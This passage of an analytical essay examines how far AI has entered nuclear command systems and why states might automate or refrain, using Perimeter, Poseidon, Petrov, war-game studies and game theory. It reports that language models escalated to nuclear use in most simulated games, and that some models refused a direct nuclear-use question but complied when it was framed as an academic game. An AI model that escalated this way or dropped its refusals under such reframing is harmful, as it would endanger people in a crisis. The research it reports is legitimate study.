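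It is harder to say how much the crew protected anyone. Its instructions were to fire once the conditions were met, so in one sense the officers were there to complete a procedure. Yarynich thought that a young officer alone in the bunker, with explosions shaking the walls, might not fire, since half the world would already be gone. But the officers, like the leader in Lin's example, would have had almost no information beyond the sensor readings and the silence on the line.

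In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that the Soviet-era Perimeter system still existed and was on combat duty. Russian officers have since mentioned improvements without explaining them. The original system checked a short list of fixed conditions, which is rule-based automation. It is unknown whether Russia has added machine learning, for example to interpret the sensor readings, so Perimeter does not prove that Russia has put AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

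It is still a reason to ask about the rest of Russia's command system, about which very little is public. Russia has modern warning satellites and radars that surely process data automatically, but claims that they use machine learning are inferences.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a different case because its automation begins after launch. It is a very large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a weapon with intercontinental range, and in October 2025 he announced a test in which a submarine had launched one and its reactor had propelled it. The official confirmation of the weapon and the test is Putin's word, and claims about Poseidon's speed and destructive power are much less certain.

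Part of the evidence that the Poseidon torpedo is autonomous comes from physics. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle at great depth is out of contact with its operators most of the time. A journey of 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would take more than three days. In that time Poseidon would have to keep its course, avoid the seabed and other obstacles, and deal with faults on its own. This requires a good navigation system but not necessarily a neural network, since older techniques might be enough.

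An intercontinental missile also finds its own way to the target, and nobody calls that machine control of nuclear weapons. Poseidon differs in the time between the order and the explosion, which is long enough that a war could end before the weapon arrives. Russia has not explained whether it could call Poseidon back, or what the weapon would do if it couldn't reach its target. Some analysts have speculated about a version that waits near an enemy coast until something triggers it, which would be much closer to a fail-deadly system, but Putin described no such version.

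The US Senate draft would cover this possibility for American weapons, because it would ban AI from deciding on a "detonation" as well as a launch. No Russian law or pledge is known to do the same.

### China

China has changed its warning system more than any other part of its NC3. For decades it planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, so it had little need to detect missiles in flight. It has since put infrared warning satellites in orbit and built large radars. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping with the system. The Pentagon concludes in its annual reports on China's military that Beijing is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", which is essentially launch on warning.

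That conclusion is credibly reported at best, since it comes from a rival with its own reasons to stress the threat. China's building programme fits it. China has about 620 nuclear warheads and has built roughly 320 missile silos, according to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, a summary by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan of a New York Times investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. Silos are more useful to a state that can launch its missiles before an attack arrives. But silos can also make an enemy spread its warheads across more targets, so they don't prove that China has adopted the policy.

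In the Chinese studies, researchers treat AI mainly as an American threat. They fear that American software will find and track China's missiles well enough to make a first strike tempting. Some at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing argue that this would leave China's leaders to choose between launch on warning and the risk of losing the whole arsenal. Al Bayan reports a fear that decision time could shrink from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

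The 90-second figure reflects what some Chinese researchers fear and is not a measurement of what the United States can do. Software can't make a missile fly faster, so an intercontinental missile would still take close to half an hour to arrive. The researchers may have in mind a strike from much nearer, or the time a mobile launcher would have to escape after American sensors found it.

There is less information about China's own work with AI. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of the same investigation, reports that Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI can protect China's nuclear forces. Al Bayan also mentions work on algorithms that would help ballistic and hypersonic missiles manoeuvre around American defences. Its sources are media reports and military journal articles, which are fairly weak support, and the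 work concerns only missile guidance.

The most specific Chinese source on AI decision support is a 2026 study by researchers at two military institutes. They warned that hurried adoption could endanger command systems, because algorithms might amplify false data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous choices. Other Chinese researchers worry about automation bias among commanders. China's military is evidently thinking about AI in command, but outsiders can't tell whether it is discussing systems it has, systems it wants, or systems its researchers would like to prevent.

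According to the Bulgarian account, no formal talks followed the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi Jinping about human control, so American officials have had little chance to ask China about its use of AI in nuclear systems. It is therefore an inference that China uses AI for nuclear warning and decision support, though a reasonable one given its large investment in military AI and warning sensors. There is no evidence that China has automated the launch decision.

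### Britain and France

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for AI somewhere in those systems, but the ministry has not announced a particular use.

Britain might end up with AI in its missile warning system without building any. It runs a radar at Fylingdales in northern England as part of a network with the United States, and it receives American warning data. If American centres start to use machine learning to filter that data, British leaders would see the filtered version. This is an inference from how the two countries already work together.

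Britain has prepared for the problem that Perimeter was built to solve, the loss of its leadership in an attack, without giving a computer any part in the decision. Each prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A commander who had lost contact with London would open the submarine's safe and read the letter.

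France has made the same pledge as Britain and the United States. It has a large military AI programme, and its nuclear forces consist of submarines and aircraft, but no official statement or detailed report links the programme to those forces.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has said at the United Nations that AI could improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which suggests interest but doesn't confirm a project. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, makes a claim about India's conventional forces in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026). He describes the risk that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, then writes that India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

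It isn't clear how much of the description Kimball means to apply. Indian weapons did hit a Pakistani air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but India denied that it had attacked nuclear sites. Kimball gives no details about AI's role, and it remains unproven that AI chose the target. If AI did choose it, the strike would be a case of AI affecting nuclear risk from entirely outside NC3, the kind of risk Pakistan complained about when it abstained on the UN resolution.

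Nothing specific is known about AI in Pakistan's or Israel's nuclear systems. Israel's forces have used AI heavily to generate targets in Gaza, according to Israeli journalists. This shows that Israel has the skills and is willing to use them in war, but not whether anybody has applied them to nuclear planning.

A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but no public evidence shows that software would launch the strike.

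### Is there a race?

Analysts disagree about how fast AI is entering nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp said in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was one concern among many at the Pentagon and was "clearly taking a back seat". They saw the department concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were "racing to integrate AI tools" into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The same month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described integration as under way and the safeguards as missing.

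Some of this disagreement arises because the sources were discussing different things. Scharre and Depp were asked about the Pentagon's priorities, and a low priority in a huge department can still advance. Kimball was describing three countries, and he mentioned conventional and nuclear systems in the same sentence. The race is easy to see in conventional systems, since the United States has already fought a war with AI-assisted intelligence and planning.

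Scharre and Depp have the stronger argument about nuclear command for now. Their description fits what Strategic Command has said and the slow replacement of old equipment. Kimball doesn't identify a programme in any of the three countries that would show a race inside NC3. The public evidence on Russia and China is too thin to show whether they are moving quickly or slowly. But the Defense Innovation Unit made its announcement after Scharre and Depp spoke, so their judgment could soon be out of date.

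Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, expects AI to spread much further. He told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", and that AI has to be throughout the American system because it would help so much with warning and detection. The only thing he would keep it out of is the decision to use the weapons. If his view is common among officials, AI's minor role is temporary, and the United States would see no conflict between its pledge and using AI widely in the systems that support the president.

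Kimball's alarm also makes more sense if AI outside NC3 can still affect a launch decision. According to Al Bayan, Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times that no state has given AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI systems now shape all the information and analysis behind a decision to launch. No public evidence shows that AI shapes all of it, but it is hard to dispute that AI shapes some of it in the United States, where intelligence officers already use AI.

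### From warning to launch

The evidence looks quite different at each step between the first sign of an attack and the weapon's arrival.

| Step | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | American experiments with AI that separates missiles from clutter | Officially confirmed as development |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | American plan to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Officially confirmed as a plan |
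| Advising the leader | AI-assisted intelligence from conventional forces could reach a leader in a crisis | Inferred |
| Deciding to launch | None for AI; Perimeter can pass the authority to a human crew | No known case |
| Carrying the order | American work on AI for the cyber defence of NC3 | Credibly reported |
| Releasing the weapon | None; Hays discusses AI only as a possibility | No known case |
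| Steering the weapon | Poseidon would have to navigate alone for days | Inferred |

AI may spread unevenly through nuclear systems, as the step just before release shows. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which open only with the right code. Hays suggests that AI could help check that a code is genuine or that nobody has tampered with a lock. But the designers meant the locks to slow release and leave time for a last human check. Software that sped up this step would work against that purpose, whereas faster processing of radar data gives people more time to think.

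The American evidence is somewhat reassuring about whether AI will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he proposed in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for that decision, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would. They apparently had no plan to do so. There is no comparable testimony from inside the Russian, Chinese or North Korean governments.

The lack of a known case is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Perimeter, then the most automated nuclear command system in the world, went on duty in 1985, and the Western public first learned of it in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in The New York Times. It stayed out of public view for those eight years even though it needed bunkers, rockets and test flights. A software change in an existing bunker would be far easier to hide.

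## Why would a government give AI a larger nuclear role, and why would it hold back?

Outsiders can see very little of the software in nuclear systems, so a government's interests are often the best guide to what it would do with AI. Governments have the clearest reason to adopt AI in missile warning, where it could give a leader more time and better information. They mostly have an interest in keeping AI out of the launch decision, because a leader who hands that decision to a machine gives up control of the country's most dangerous weapons. A government that expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders or destroy its missiles could choose to let a machine decide anyway.

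### Short warnings and too much data

Speed is the most obvious reason to give AI a larger nuclear role. Advocates of automation argue that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave leaders even less time to respond, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Delegating Destruction*.

Software could save some of this time. If it cut the time a warning centre needs to sort its sensor readings from four minutes to one, the leader would have three more minutes to think or to telephone somebody. This argument doesn't apply to automating the launch decision, because that would save time only by removing the leader, who is the person who needs it.

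AI can also process more satellite and radar data than people can, which could mean fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. The benefit is smaller for a country whose adversary has only a few missiles, since there is less to track. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. A tool that discards false tracks is probably more useful to a leader than one that writes more reports.

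### Fear of a first strike

Some governments worry more about surviving an attack than about interpreting a warning. If a strike kills the leaders before they can order retaliation, the remaining missiles may be useless. A machine could guarantee retaliation, which was roughly the purpose of the Soviet Perimeter system. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for a US version in 2019, writing that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

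Most governments have other ways to deal with this. They can put missiles on submarines, or let commanders fire if the capital is destroyed. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to officers in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft of their paper. The former officials on ChinaTalk discussed why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. The motive should be strongest in a state that has few safe submarines and does not trust its officers.

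Conventional war could strengthen the incentive to automate nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that AI may speed up conventional fighting so much that a country fears losing within days, and automates those forces in case the enemy then attacks its leadership.

Counterforce, or targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons, appeals to stronger states. A government that could use AI to find the opponent's submarines or mobile launchers might destroy weapons that would otherwise hit its own cities. Its leader would give up no authority, so the main drawback is how the opponent reacts.

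### Threats that a leader cannot take back

Automation might also help a state coerce others through threats. Nuclear threats against another nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out invites destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because only the other driver can then swerve to prevent a crash.

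An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more believable because the leader could no longer back down. A president who threatens nuclear war over a small country may lose their nerve, but a computer will carry out its instructions even if the result is suicidal.

An automated nuclear system deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and thinks that nobody will switch it off. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, so deterring the West can hardly have been its main purpose. The off switch is a harder problem. A leader needs one to stop a mistake, but the opponent will suspect that the leader could also use it to back down.

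A government could also bluff by announcing an automated system it never built. It would get some of the benefit with none of the risk of a malfunction. States are very unlikely to show an enemy their source code, so the enemy would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and its own judgment of how desperate the leader is. The possibility of a bluff makes honest threats less believable, but it also gives a leader a reason not to build a real system.

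### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 117 British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

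In one version Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if its sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, to measure whether people believed the threat, and whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, to measure whether the threat worked.

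| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing Putin's line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |

The two headline figures from this research therefore measure different things. The 9-point figure is the drop in the share of MPs who would cross the line, while the public figure is the rise in people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would launch. In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz put that rise at over 13 points, which may come from the second public sample. The journal paper gives 12.3 points for the first sample and uses "over thirteen" for the fear that Russia would launch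 by mistake.

MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may instead have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters.

The apparent size of the effect also depends on the measure. In the Schwartz and Horowitz draft, automating the threat moved MPs by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, while replacing a vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's own control moved them by 0.39. So a leader could get most of the benefit by making an explicit threat without automating it.

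The design also has limits. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on, which would be difficult to prove in practice. Nine points among 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people, and few of the MPs are experts on nuclear weapons. Each MP read both versions and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although earlier studies suggest that this rarely changes the results much. A survey also can't reproduce the fear or political pressure of a real crisis.

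The experiment measured how the target of a threat reacts, not whether a leader would accept the danger of making one. I expect that mainly leaders who are already losing a war would be tempted to try coercion.

### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when the leader orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one goal often hurt the other. Locks on warheads make an unauthorised launch harder, but they could delay an authorised one. Letting officers fire on their own authority makes retaliation more certain, but an officer could misjudge the situation.

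Automated retaliation makes a nuclear response to an attack more certain, but it also raises the risk of an accidental launch. Whether the benefit justifies the risk depends on how well a state can already retaliate. A country with missile submarines at sea can do so after almost any attack, so automation would add little while creating a new way to start a war by accident. A country with a few missiles at known bases has more to gain.

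AI can also help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it could strengthen human control by guarding access to the weapons. This use appeals to almost any government because the leader gives up no authority.

Hacking is another reason for caution. The Schwartz and Horowitz draft describes war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. A government that connects more software to its launch system may give its enemies more to attack.

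Leaders also want to keep the launch decision for themselves. This makes most of them reluctant to automate it, but it could lead a dictator to do so. A dictator who might die in the first minutes of a war needs someone or something else to be able to retaliate, and might choose a machine over generals who could plot a coup. The dictator would then have to trust the engineers who program and maintain the machine instead of the generals.

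### What Petrov knew

In November 1979, a training tape set off a false alarm in the American nuclear warning system. Officers discovered the mistake by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. An AI with its own connection to the stations might have caught the error too, so that connection mattered as much as whether a person or a machine did the checking.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, with its highest level of confidence. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a command centre outside Moscow, called army headquarters and reported a malfunction, as Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) describe in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

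Petrov could not see whether the missiles were real. He knew that the satellite system could fail, and he later told reporters that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The second reason was a judgment about what an attacker would want, which sensors cannot measure.

By not passing on the warning, Petrov removed one chance for the Soviet leadership to make a terrible mistake. Nazir and Imtiaz think that Soviet retaliation would otherwise have been "almost certain", but this is too confident, because his superiors could also have doubted the warning or waited for ground radar to confirm it.

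The 1983 case also supports using better software, because a modern model trained on thousands of reflections might have recognised this one and not raised the alarm. Such a model would not have helped in 1979, when the false data looked exactly like an attack. A government could reasonably conclude that it should use AI to read the sensors but keep people who can check other evidence.

Those people need to be willing to disagree with the machine. The undergraduate thesis behind *AI-nuclear integration* put participants in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system advising them, and found evidence of automation bias. Petrov had less reason to defer to his computer because he understood how it could fail.

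Giving the software political information is not an easy fix either. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. According to the Schwartz and Horowitz draft, this contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Historians still dispute how close the scare came to war.

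### Language models in nuclear war games

Language models can at least process political context, so a government might want their advice in a crisis. Researchers have tested how the models behave in war games. The best-known test is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers.

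The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a full strategic attack in 76%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulated accidents escalated its action beyond what it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

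GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This is worrying for anyone who wants its advice in a nuclear crisis, because such crises usually come with deadlines.

The game's rules probably caused some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalating helped.

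League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a less structured game and got quite different results. Their AI players acted as two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and they can't say whether the goals or the free moves explain the different results.

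People have also read Payne's result as a comparison with humans. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and endorses it as accurate. But Payne's game had no human players. Better evidence comes from an earlier game about a US-China conflict, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, though that game had no nuclear options.

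A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model played an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

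The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is real but much smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each player had independently chosen nuclear use 1.9% of the time, about 45% of such games would still have included it.

A government may care more about a model's consistency than its aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In a simpler game, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about nuclear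 use but complied once the researchers called it an academic game.

None of this shows how a real command system would behave. No government is known to let a language model choose nuclear actions, and missile-tracking software doesn't assess credibility or reputation. A real leader also has advisers, allies and a family who could die. The companies have since released newer models, and a military could train or instruct its own version differently.

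The games are more relevant to planning, because staff could use them without giving AI authority over a weapon. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that if a simulation favours a first strike six times out of ten, planners will remember that number in a real crisis. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games with language models should not inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning documented evidence that the system is safe enough for that use. The disagreement between Payne's results and League and Dawson's supports Matlin's argument, since a planner could have got either answer by changing the game.

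### Where self-interest points along the chain

A government has a self-interested reason to use AI to detect and track missiles. The leader keeps full authority, engineers can test the software on many real launches, and a second kind of sensor can catch some of its mistakes. The government would still want to keep that second sensor independent of the AI software.

The arguments for and against using AI to judge whether an attack is under way are more evenly balanced. AI is useful as another opinion, but a government that relied on it alone could mistake a training tape for a real attack and start a nuclear war. For its own survival, it has good reason to keep people with independent information involved. A state that plans to launch on warning is most tempted to remove them, because every check takes time it needs to launch.

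I expect governments to use AI in advising their leaders more than self-interest justifies. An analyst who uses a language model saves hours of work today, while the harm comes only if bad advice reaches the leader in a crisis.

Most leaders have an interest in keeping the decision to launch under human control. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that they will do so. Their count is generous in including Russia and Pakistan, and Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. The leaders with an interest in automating the decision would be those of a state that doubts it could retaliate after losing them, and perhaps a leader who is losing a conventional war and sees an automated threat as the last chance to stop it.

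After the decision to launch, governments again have reasons to automate some tasks and not others. They have good reason to want software that protects communication links, because it helps real orders get through and can help block false ones. Software that releases a weapon without a crew gains little for a state whose crews are reliable, and it removes the last people who could stop a mistake. Better guidance is attractive because it helps weapons get past defences, but a leader should be wary of a weapon like Russia's Poseidon torpedo if it travels for days and nobody can call it back.

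Governments probably have the strongest incentive to adopt AI outside NC3, to find an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles. The same tools are useful in conventional war, and they don't threaten the leader's authority. A government that considered only its own forces would have few reasons to refuse them.

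## Why can restraint fail when some states do not join?

A state willing to keep AI out of some part of its nuclear forces may still adopt it because another state has, or might. AI that helps find and destroy enemy missiles gives an advantage whatever rivals do, so even a state that signed a ban has a reason to cheat. By contrast, most governments would rather not have automated launch, but one might build it if it feared that a rival was doing the same.

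An outsider is a state that has not joined an agreement and has no obligations under it. Outsiders make restraint harder in both cases, and how much harder depends mainly on whether the members see them as a threat.

### The security dilemma

No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state has to protect itself, and much of what it does for protection makes others less safe. This is the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of it. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but the large navy Britain once needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any country with a coast.

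AI that tracks missile launchers creates the same problem. The United States might want it only for early notice of an attack, but China would have to consider that it could also guide an American strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that once destroying nuclear weapons before launch becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that its own weapons are at greater risk, even if nobody plans to attack.

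A state that feels threatened may respond with more weapons instead of more AI. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The report warned that AI and better sensors could threaten US missile submarines. The proposed answer was to put long-range missiles on mobile launchers, which would give Russia and China a new American threat to worry about.

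Jervis thought that the security dilemma was worst when leaders did not understand it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreed with a senator that only countries planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. A government that reasons like this will take a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it thought that Hitler had only limited grievances. When a state refuses to join a limit on AI, the refusal alone doesn't show whether it is afraid or wants an advantage.

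### Finding and destroying enemy forces

Two simple games show how much this matters. In the first, which I'll call the targeting game, two rival states each choose whether to adopt AI that helps find and destroy enemy forces. The payoffs are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the state making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 1 |
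| State adopts | 4 | 2 |

Adopting has the higher payoff in both columns, so both states adopt and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Signing a ban does not change the payoffs, so by itself it gives neither state a reason to behave differently.

Restraint becomes possible if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose both restrain until one discovers a breach by the other, and both then adopt permanently. Each state gives each year's payoff 0.9 times the weight of the previous year's. Restraining forever is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30.

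A state that cheats secretly for *k* years gets 4 in each of those years and 2 every year after that. Averaged with the same weights, that is 4 − 2 × 0.9^*k* a year. Cheating beats the steady 3 a year from restraint if 0.9^*k* is below one half, which first happens at seven years (0.48, compared with 0.53 at six). Restraint therefore holds only if breaches are discovered within six years.

The six-year limit is sensitive to the numbers. It falls to three years if a leader gives next year a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and to one year at 0.7. With the weight kept at 0.9, a payoff of 6 for adopting alone would cut the limit to two years. This is worrying because software that made a disarming first strike possible would be worth far more than slightly better surveillance, and a state that expected to win outright would not fear later punishment.

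Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied a similar game in which two countries pause frontier AI development and either could secretly resume. The countries have to discover a breach before it becomes decisive, and the time they have to do so shrinks as computing capacity grows. In Gan's worked example, that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six months two years later, although neither country has visibly gained on the other. Even with good monitoring, a race remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country would gain by stopping alone.

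Gan's figures are also illustrative, and they are about AI development, so the number of months doesn't apply to nuclear targeting. But the window might shrink there too, because states under a ban would still build satellites, drones and data centres for permitted purposes, and each year they would have more of them that they could use to hunt submarines.

A state outside the agreement is harder to deal with than a member because it never promised restraint, and members can't pressure it by threatening to end the agreement. If members put AI into their own nuclear systems to protect themselves against that state, they also give one another a reason to suspect a breach.

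### Automating the launch

The launch game, about automated launch systems, has different payoffs. They are again illustrative.

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State adopts | 3 | 2 |

If every state does best when none of them puts AI into its nuclear systems, the situation is a Stag Hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can trap a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will.

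If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraining is worth 4*p* on average, and adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraining is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so a state restrains only if it thinks its rival is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. A government that hates the idea of automated launch would still automate if it were only 60% sure that its rival would restrain.

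This leaves out the risk that the machine fires by mistake. If that risk lowers the automating state's payoff by *c*, the threshold falls to (2 − *c*)/3. With *c* = 1, the state needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back. At *c* = 2, the threshold falls to zero, and the state has no reason to automate even if it is certain that the rival will.

A state deciding whether to automate need only weigh the risk of a mistaken launch by its own system. A mistaken launch by a rival's system would do roughly the same damage whether or not the state had automated too, so that risk is a reason to talk the rival out of automating but not a reason to copy it.

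Jervis suggests also making restraint easier by reducing what a state loses if it restrains alone. In the late 1950s some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In the launch game, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Submarines that can retaliate after any attack would have this effect, so AI that finds submarines could make automated launch more attractive.

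### How outsiders affect members

Most nuclear-armed states have more than one possible enemy. Suppose a state is 90% confident that each of its rivals will show restraint, the rivals decide independently, and a single automated rival is enough to make restraint a mistake. Restraint then makes sense for the state only if the chance that all of its rivals show restraint is at least 2/3.

| Relevant rivals | Chance that all restrain | Does restraint survive? |
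|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 81% | Yes |
| 3 | 73% | Yes |
| 4 | 66% | No, narrowly |
| 8 | 43% | No |

A state that worried about all eight others would need to be about 95% confident in each. A high accident cost could also sustain restraint, because a 43% chance is enough when *c* is 0.71 or more.

Ninety percent is a high level of confidence to have in a government that has made no commitment. Suppose instead that a state is 90% confident that a fellow member will show restraint, but only 50% confident that an outsider will. The chance that both show restraint is 45%, well below the threshold. The outsider can therefore end restraint between two members that trust each other, even if it never puts AI into its own nuclear systems. Each member may also trust the other less once it realises that the other is worried about the outsider.

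Rivals do not decide independently. If they tend to follow one another, the chance that all of them show restraint is higher than in the table, and if they always made the same choice, it would stay at 90% regardless of how many there were. But this tendency also means that one state's decision to automate could lead the rest to do the same.

Economists call an environmental treaty internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains. A treaty can meet both conditions and still have few members. A country outside a climate treaty benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. A state outside a ban on AI targeting would likewise benefit, because members would have stopped using AI to hunt its submarines while it continued to use AI to hunt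 theirs.

Outsiders have less reason to stay out of a ban on automated launch. A state with the payoffs in the launch game would gain from restraint if it trusted the others, so a state that refuses to join probably either distrusts them or values automation more than those payoffs imply. It might also hold back without signing anything. Members should care more about what an outsider builds than about whether it joins, although a signature could make them more confident of its restraint.

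### Do states have to match their rivals?

In both games, a state is worse off if it restrains while its rival adopts. That assumption is often doubtful for automated launch. Russia's Perimeter system does not stop an American president from retaliating, and the United States has not built a copy in the three decades since Perimeter became public. Jervis argues more generally that a state that can survive being cheated need not match every weapon and can wait to see what its rivals do. If such a state got more from restraining alone than the 2 it gets when both adopt, it would restrain whatever its rival did.

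The assumption is stronger for AI targeting, since a state whose missiles become easier to find has to respond. Copying the rival's software may not help, because finding the enemy's submarines doesn't hide one's own. Su and colleagues expect states to consider adding different kinds of nuclear forces or adopting launch on warning, which might well be more dangerous than the rival's software.

AI targeting might also be worth less than governments hope. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and that cyber operations or AI-directed attacks could not easily disrupt them. If the payoff from adopting alone were less than 3, the targeting game would become a Stag Hunt too, and states could sustain restraint if they trusted each other.

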